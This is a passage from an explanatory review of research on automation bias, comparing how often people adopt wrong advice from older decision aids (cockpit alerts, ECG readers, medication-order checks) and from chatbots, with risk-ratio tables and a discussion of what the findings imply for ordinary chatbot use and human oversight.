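Professional pilots did no better in a more realistic simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the pilots answered on a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

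Skitka tested whether people in the simulator had followed false instructions because they disbelieved the gauges or because they never looked at them. She asked 70 students to imagine that a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer. Students who imagined a similar conflict in a car showed no such preference either. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had followed false instructions mainly because they didn't check the gauges before acting. The people who questioned an assistant about news videos seem to have made a similar mistake, since they lost far less accuracy when they had watched the relevant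 part.

### Computer readings of heart traces

The best-known review of this research in medicine is *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011). It covers 74 relevant studies, found in a search of 13,821 papers, and estimates that wrong advice from a medical decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives the counts behind the estimate.

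The estimated 26 percent increase in wrong decisions rests on only four experiments, each with a comparison group that had no aid. In three of them, by Hillson, Tsai and Southern and their colleagues, participants interpreted electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a wrong interpretation from a computer. In the fourth, by Sowan and colleagues, nurses looked for mistakes in medication orders that were either computer-generated or handwritten. Altogether, people made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases with the faulty aid and 172 of 407 without it. The margin of error for the increase runs from 11 to 44 percent.

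The estimate is less reliable than it looks, for two reasons. Sowan's nurses were checking an order that contained a mistake, which isn't really following a recommendation. And Goddard describes 105 cases in Southern's experiment, 56 with the computer's reading and 49 without, but her pooled counts are 112 and 98, twice as many. She seems to have counted two decisions per case as separate cases, which makes the margin of error a little too narrow.

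Goddard also describes four studies that used a different measure, the share of all cases in which a clinician changed a correct answer to a wrong one after consulting a system. It ranged from 6 to 11 percent. These figures are low partly because the total includes every case in which the clinician was wrong to begin with or the system gave good information. In one of the four, by Westbrook, clinicians had 29 percent of answers correct before using the system and 50 percent afterwards, and 7 percent of all answers went from correct to wrong, which is about a quarter of the answers that had been correct at the start.

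### Eighty percent and twenty percent

Berger and colleagues report some of the lowest adoption rates. Their ten datasets contain 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. When people disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 80 percent of the time if its advice was wrong, and adopted the advice only 34 percent of the time if it was right. Most of the advisors were conventional programs that returned a label or a probability, and only one was a chatbot, ChatGPT 3.5, which checked political headlines. The same tendencies appeared in all ten datasets.

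People adopted 20 percent of the wrong advice in these experiments and 80 percent in Shaw and Nave's. But Berger and colleagues counted only people who already had a different answer and were therefore the hardest to persuade. Shaw and Nave counted people who chose to open the chat, some of whom probably already had the wrong answer in mind.

Berger and colleagues' figure can be roughly converted to Shaw and Nave's scale. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was wrong in about 23 of every 100 cases. The person's own answer differed from the AI's in 13 of those 23, and was the same mistake in the other 10. If people switched to the AI's answer in a fifth of the 13 and kept their own answer in the 10, about 55 percent of the 23 final answers matched the wrong advice. The comparable figure from Shaw and Nave is 80 percent.

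People who opened Shaw and Nave's chat and received wrong advice lost about 59 percent of the answers they would otherwise have got right. The figure in Berger and colleagues' data is 20 percent, which measures the same kind of loss because the decisions had two options.

That is still a sizeable gap. But in six of the ten datasets, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while Shaw and Nave gave tempting answers to people who had asked for help. A conventional aid would probably also mislead many people under those conditions.

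Berger and colleagues' data give another reason not to treat agreement with an AI as evidence of its influence, because people often make the same mistakes on their own. The researchers propose that a person and an AI answer separately and that a second person, who has seen neither answer, break any tie. When the AI was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, the second person made the AI's mistake 53 percent of the time.

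The net harm in these datasets was small. People with wrong advice were about 5 percentage points less accurate than people with no advice, and people with correct advice were about 5 points more accurate. A 20 percent switch rate implies a loss of around 11 points. The difference may arise because the switch rate leaves out people who first made the AI's mistake and then corrected it.

### One scale for old and new

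Goddard and colleagues used the risk ratio in their review, so the same measure allows a direct comparison. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people working alone got 54.2 percent of the puzzles wrong, and people whose chatbot had the wrong answer got 68.5 percent wrong. Shaw and Nave don't report a risk ratio for these rates, but dividing the second by the first gives 1.26, the same as Goddard and colleagues' estimate.

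The last column of the table shows the share of correct answers that people lost because of wrong advice. The clinical rows come from Goddard's counts, and the row for people who opened the chat uses the rough estimate of 59 percent.

| Experiment | Wrong without the aid | Wrong with the faulty aid | Risk ratio | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces (Hillson) | 70% | 87% | 1.24 | 57% |
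| Heart traces (Tsai) | 43% | 52% | 1.19 | 15% |
| Heart traces (Southern) | 26% | 40% | 1.57 | 20% |
| Medication orders (Sowan) | 40% | 53% | 1.31 | 21% |
| All four clinical experiments | 42% | 54% | 1.26 | 21% |
| Simulated cockpit, false instructions (Skitka) | about 0% | 65% | – | 65% |
| Puzzles, everyone with the chat window (Shaw and Nave) | 54% | 69% | 1.26 | 31% |
| Puzzles, only people who opened the chat (Shaw and Nave) | 54% | 81% | 1.50 | 59% |

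The match at 1.26 is mostly coincidence. The clinicians and nurses were shown the faulty material, while Shaw and Nave's participants did not open the chat on nearly half of the wrong-advice puzzles. Counting only the people who opened it raises the ratio to about 1.5.

The ratio also cannot exceed about 1.85 for the puzzles or about 2.4 for the pooled clinical experiments. Hillson's and Tsai's experiments have nearly the same ratio, but Hillson's participants lost more than half of their correct answers after seeing the computer's reading, while Tsai's lost only 15 percent. Hillson's participants were wrong 70 percent of the time without it, so the ratio had little room to rise. There is no ratio for Skitka's false instructions because almost nobody went wrong without them.

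The share of correct answers lost is a fairer measure, and it ranges from 15 to 65 percent for the older aids. Shaw and Nave's chatbot falls inside that range whether or not the count includes people who ignored it. The type of task and how easily people could check the advice seem to matter more than whether a language model wrote it. However, Hillson's figure comes from small groups, and Skitka's students were busy with a joystick when they received the false instructions.

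### Physicians with ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 that is the closest chatbot equivalent of the clinical experiments. The 44 participants, physicians in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half.

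Three other physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each response came from. Scores averaged 84.9 percent with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3 percent with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 20 points. The participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1 percent in the flawed group. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

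These results don't give a risk ratio like the one in Goddard's review, because no group worked without ChatGPT. The gap combines the help from correct recommendations with the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarises a better match, a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

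| | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with little experience | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Radiologists with moderate experience | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |
| Shaw and Nave's participants | 71.0% | 31.5% | 40 points |
| Physicians with ChatGPT, first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14 points |

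The last row understates the effect because physicians in the flawed group still received correct recommendations for three of the six patients. If the averages cover all six, and the two groups did equally well on the three correct cases, the gap on the flawed cases was about 29 points, or 37 using the adjusted figures. Even so, bare ratings lowered the performance of experienced radiologists by as much, and that of inexperienced ones by considerably more. The radiologists saw every suggestion whether they wanted it or not, which probably explains some of the difference.

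Neither experiment gave a language model and a conventional aid to people doing the same task. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, which compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only conventional diagnostic resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76 percent for those with the language model and 74 percent for those without it, a difference well within chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Goh and colleagues planted no errors, so the trial can't show which aid's errors people adopt more readily. It does suggest that physicians left most of the model's good advice unused, much as the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets did.

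### Aversion and appreciation

Research on older systems has produced two terms for how people treat advice from machines. Jones and colleagues attribute the term "algorithm aversion", for trusting computers less than would be rational, to Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), and "algorithm appreciation", for trusting them too much, to Logg and colleagues (2019).

How the researchers present the advice may explain part of the conflict. People who have already answered must admit a mistake to follow the machine, so they look averse to its advice. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine were right 51 percent of the time alone, while the program was right 87 percent of the time, so they would have done much better by agreeing with it more. Skitka's students, by contrast, received an instruction in the middle of a demanding task, and following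 it was the easiest thing to do. They look appreciative of the aid, even though they underestimated its accuracy when asked.

Chatbots have also produced both patterns. People accepted nearly every wrong film detail that StepFun's model supplied, while the physicians in Goh and colleagues' study hardly improved when using a model that outperformed them. The preference for machines over people predates chatbots too. In a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, cited by Goddard, participants were inclined to trust an automated aid more than a human one. Jones and colleagues found that a record of correct answers increased a language model's influence more than a human advisor's, but they didn't compare the model with an older kind of program.

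### What a chatbot adds

A cockpit message is one fixed line, so a pilot who doubts it can only check other sources, whereas a person who doubts a chatbot can ask it why and may get a plausible defence of the wrong answer. The best evidence that this matters comes from Jones and colleagues, whose participants adopted a wrong answer 42 percent of the time after a conversation and 17 percent after a one-line hint. The hint is a reasonable stand-in for an older decision aid, and its rate is close to the 20 percent in Berger and colleagues' data.

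A chatbot also covers many more subjects than earlier decision aids. A program that reads heart traces does only that, so a cardiologist who uses it every day can learn which traces it tends to misread. Someone who asks a chatbot about tax and then about a rash has little chance to learn where it tends to be wrong, and often has nothing like a gauge to check its answers against. Fluent prose could make this worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that generative models increase automation bias because their language sounds more certain than the output warrants, but notes that the studies it identified did not test this directly.

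Skitka's aid, by contrast, gave no reasons and could not converse. The students knew it could be wrong, and accurate gauges were on the same screen, but they still followed two thirds of its false instructions. So fluent prose can't be essential for people to accept a machine's errors.

A longer reply also gives people more chances to notice an error. Kim and colleagues' participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which a bare alert can't do. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, conversation raised the adoption of correct answers much more than that of wrong ones.

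The same remedies have also had similar results with both kinds of system. In a second simulator experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions did not change how many false ones students followed. Adding a second crew member made no difference either, nor did training that told students they must check. Training that explained the two kinds of automation error did help. Students followed 2.6 of the six false instructions after it, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. General reminders from chatbots have also had mostly weak effects.

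Conversation is therefore the one feature with good experimental evidence behind it, and it matters only when people converse with the chatbot. Someone who copies a single reply is using the chatbot much as a pilot uses an alert, so the older experiments are probably a fair guide for that person.

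## What do these experiments say about ordinary chatbot use?

The experiments show that people often accept wrong answers from a chatbot. The results are less useful for estimating how often chatbots mislead ordinary users, because that also depends on how often chatbots err. Researchers usually made theirs err far more often than current ones do on similar questions. Accepting a wrong answer isn't always poor judgment, because anyone who relies on a source that is usually right will sometimes accept its mistakes.

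### When is following a wrong answer a mistake?

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a person and a chatbot disagree, so that exactly one of them is right. Call the chatbot's accuracy on such questions *a* and the person's accuracy *h*, and assume that their errors are independent. The chatbot is right and the person wrong with probability a(1 − h), and the reverse happens with probability h(1 − a). When they disagree, the chance that the chatbot is right is therefore

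a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

If the chatbot is right 90 percent of the time and the person is guessing, this is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 percent. If the chatbot is right half the time and the person 46 percent of the time, it is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.23), or 54 percent. The result is above 50 percent whenever the chatbot is more accurate than the person, so a person with nothing else to go on should side with whichever of the two is more accurate. A person who sensibly sides with a more accurate chatbot will adopt every wrong answer it gives, and a researcher who looks only at wrong-advice trials will record total overreliance.

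The second pair of figures is for Shaw and Nave's first experiment. The software picked right and wrong answers at random, so errors were independent by design. Even a participant who knew that the chatbot was wrong half the time would have gained slightly by following it. Participants with the chatbot scored about 51 percent, against 46 percent for people working alone. At the published rates, the chatbot would have lowered the average score only if it had been wrong on more than about 64 percent of the puzzles. If it had been right 90 percent of the time and people had reacted to its answers in the same way, they would have solved about 67 percent.

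People and AI systems often make the same mistakes, so their errors are not independent. With two options, this strengthens the case for following the more accurate party, because a shared mistake never appears as a disagreement. In a rough check using Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was right in 77 percent of all cases and in about 62 percent of those where it disagreed with the person. The formula, which ignores shared mistakes, gives 60 percent for disagreements. People who always switched to the AI's answer would therefore have done better in disagreements than the people in these datasets, who were right in about 52 percent of them.

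The formula leaves out a third choice, which is to check the answer. Someone who has worked through the lily-pad puzzle and is 99 percent sure of their own answer should reject "24 days" even from a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time, because the chance that the chatbot is right in this case is only about 8 percent. Checking takes seconds, so skipping it is a mistake if the answer matters at all. Participants in the film experiments had no such easy way to check, so their mistake is harder to identify.

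### Can people who follow the chatbot also check it?

Following a good chatbot may be the best way to get a high score, but someone who always follows it can't catch its errors. Suppose a chatbot is right in 90 of 100 cases and a reviewer accepts all 100 answers. The reviewer scores 90 percent, perhaps more than they would alone, but misses all ten errors. Berger and colleagues point out that the European AI Act calls for human oversight of AI in high-stakes uses. That oversight depends on people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which was weak in most of these experiments.

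*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) illustrates the problem using errors that a model made on its own. The paper examined 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, where a human check should be most useful, and the model got 76 of them wrong. One kind of help, which apparently showed people the model's two leading answers, raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right. On those it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, a gain that could easily be due to chance. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. Their accuracy on those questions didn't fall, though, so many of them would probably have answered wrong without seeing it.

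A separate problem is that Shaw and Nave's participants gained more in confidence than in accuracy. People who feel sure of an answer are probably less likely to ask a colleague or look for another source. Shaw and Nave also worry that users may not know when or why they have deferred to a chatbot. People who think they worked out an answer themselves have no reason to reconsider it when they learn that the chatbot is unreliable.

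### Are rare errors harder to catch?

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong on about half the puzzles, and the film chatbot was wrong almost every time. Chatbots in ordinary use make far fewer mistakes. On 9 July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 their six film questions. By the researchers' own list of acceptable answers, about 13 of the 18 replies were right. GPT-5.5 and Gemini each got five, and Claude got three. Claude called the turtle purple and declined to name one animal for the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, because the design changes from album to album.

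These replies are one set from a single day, but the researchers had chosen the questions because models tend to fail them. Copying the chatbot sharply lowered scores in the experiment, but a participant who copied these replies would have scored about 72 percent, more than double the 28 percent that unpaid people scored working alone.

People adopt far fewer wrong answers when a chatbot makes fewer errors. If it gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong and people accept 60 percent of the errors, they adopt 300 wrong answers. If it gets 20 wrong, they adopt at most 20.

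People would probably catch a smaller share of wrong answers in ordinary chatbot use than in these experiments, judging by research on other tasks. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching its displays for failures. When the system was as reliable as real ones, participants were much worse at spotting failures. They trusted it more as it became more reliable, and monitored it less well as they gained experience with it.

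Psychologists studying visual search have found something similar. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) describes a well-known effect in which people miss a high proportion of rare targets, a concern for doctors reading mammograms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) measured the effect in people labelling images. In one of its studies, they missed more than half the targets when only 10 percent of the images contained one. Combining several people's judgments made the results worse at that rate, because most of them made the same mistake. If people miss errors in chatbot answers in the same way, a second reader may not help much.

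Seeing an error may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw an AI agent as it carried out tasks. Some of its work contained mistakes that caused no visible failure. When such a mistake came right after a task that had visibly failed, people fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but a user whose chatbot fails once a week would see far more than one correct answer between failures.

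People respond to how often a tool fails, but only weakly. Participants in Anthis and colleagues' experiment watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it and earn $0.50 if it drew a new one correctly. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If bids had depended only on the chance of success, a drop from nine successes in ten to five should have lowered them by about 20 cents, not six. But participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may also have doubted their own skill.

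None of these experiments planted rare errors in a chatbot's answers to ordinary questions. Marcoccia and colleagues say they don't know whether people would stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent if the advice were usually right. In ordinary use, people could therefore accept a given error more readily than they did in the laboratory, while seeing far fewer errors.

### Low stakes and closed books

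Participants in these experiments lost little by being wrong. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that people judging whether two faces matched did much worse when the AI's prediction was wrong, and suggests that people may agree with an AI more readily in an experiment, where mistakes have no consequences for them. The payments for film answers give this some support, since even ten cents made people somewhat more accurate. Nobody knows how much more accurate people would be if their job or reputation were at risk.

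Many of the researchers also asked participants not to use other sources, which removes one of the better protections and probably makes a chatbot look more harmful than it would be to someone who checks. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated the accuracy of claims on which an AI fact-checker was unsure. Showing them the evidence and search results without the AI's verdict was the only form of help that made them more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong.

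Most people may not check, however. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content, and one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without checking it. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest lifting the ban would change less than one might hope.

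Participants may also trust a chatbot because a university gave it to them, since they could reasonably assume that researchers would supply a working tool. The experiments covered here didn't vary who supplied the chatbot, so the size of this effect is unknown. Similarly, a customer who believes an airline's chatbot about the airline's own rules is trusting the airline as much as the chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site.

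### Who took part, and with which models

Most of the evidence comes from English-speaking online workers and students, with a few exceptions such as readers of health texts in Poland and physicians in Pakistan. Marcoccia and colleagues limited all but their first study to people in the United States. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared workers from Prolific with tutors on decisions about teaching. When the AI suggested a wrong answer with no explanation, the Prolific workers were wrong 76 percent of the time and the tutors 66 percent. Studies of online workers may therefore somewhat overstate how often people who know the job adopt wrong answers, but the difference here was small.

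Skilled people using an AI for its normal purpose can do far better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams that answered questions together with AI systems. When a team's first answer was correct, it switched to a wrong answer from the AI only 1.7 percent of the time. The teams missed 3.9 percent of their chances to be helped by the AI. The 1.7 percent is not directly comparable with the 59 percent estimated for Shaw and Nave's chat users, because it seems to include every question the team first got right, even those where the AI agreed. If the AI had given a wrong answer to one in ten of those questions, the teams would have accepted it about 17 percent of the time, which is still much lower than 59 percent and close to the rate for older decision aids. Teams that were better at the quiz were not reliably better at using the AI.

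Newer models have replaced those used in many of the experiments, including the ones by Shaw and Nave and by Spatharioti and colleagues. This matters less when researchers chose the wrong answer themselves than when they relied on the model to make mistakes, though newer models may still justify a wrong answer differently. People caught some of the errors in earlier experiments because of contradictions, and a model that writes better would presumably produce fewer of those. Shaw and Nave also point out that they observed people during a single session, whereas ordinary users talk to the same chatbot for months and may learn where it fails or stop checking its answers.

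Some of the most striking results come from papers that circulated as preprints, before journal review, including Shaw and Nave's and Marcoccia and colleagues'. The Marcoccia paper says in one place that payment raised accuracy only when AI advice was unavailable, but its figures show the opposite. Both teams have posted their data and analysis plans, so other researchers can check the numbers.

### Errors outside the laboratory

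Bean and colleagues' medical trial is the closest test of ordinary use. Members of the public did worse with language models than the models did alone. According to Blanchard and colleagues, they did worse both at identifying a condition and at deciding what to do about it. If the participants had simply copied good answers, they would have scored close to the models. The result therefore looks more like the underuse of good advice in Berger and colleagues' datasets than like surrender.

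It also suggests that errors can come from incomplete questions, a source that most planted-error experiments leave out. Shaw and Nave's participants could type in the whole puzzle, but a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention, and a chatbot may give a poor answer if the patient omits the important one. Spatharioti and colleagues saw a small version of this in the car-buying experiment, where people's wording affected which reply they got.

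Other evidence shows that errors get past people who had a strong reason to check and an easy way to do it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a large audit of scholarly work across many disciplines, looked for citations of publications that don't exist, which a search for the title would usually expose. The audit treats these as the easiest hallucinations to detect, and a false claim about a real publication would be much harder to find. Lawyers have made the same mistake with more to lose. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a court brief that cited six cases a language model had invented, and Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for similar filings.

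Like the experiments, these cases show that experience, high stakes and access to sources don't guarantee that people will catch an error. They can't show how often people miss errors, because nobody counts the false citations that authors and lawyers deleted before submitting their work. Ibrahim and colleagues faced the same limit when they had three language models search 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database for cases in which people relied on an AI system without adequate checking. The number of such cases grew as AI spread between 2015 and 2025, but their share of all reported incidents stayed fairly steady. Growing use of AI would likely produce that pattern even if people were no more inclined to believe it than before.
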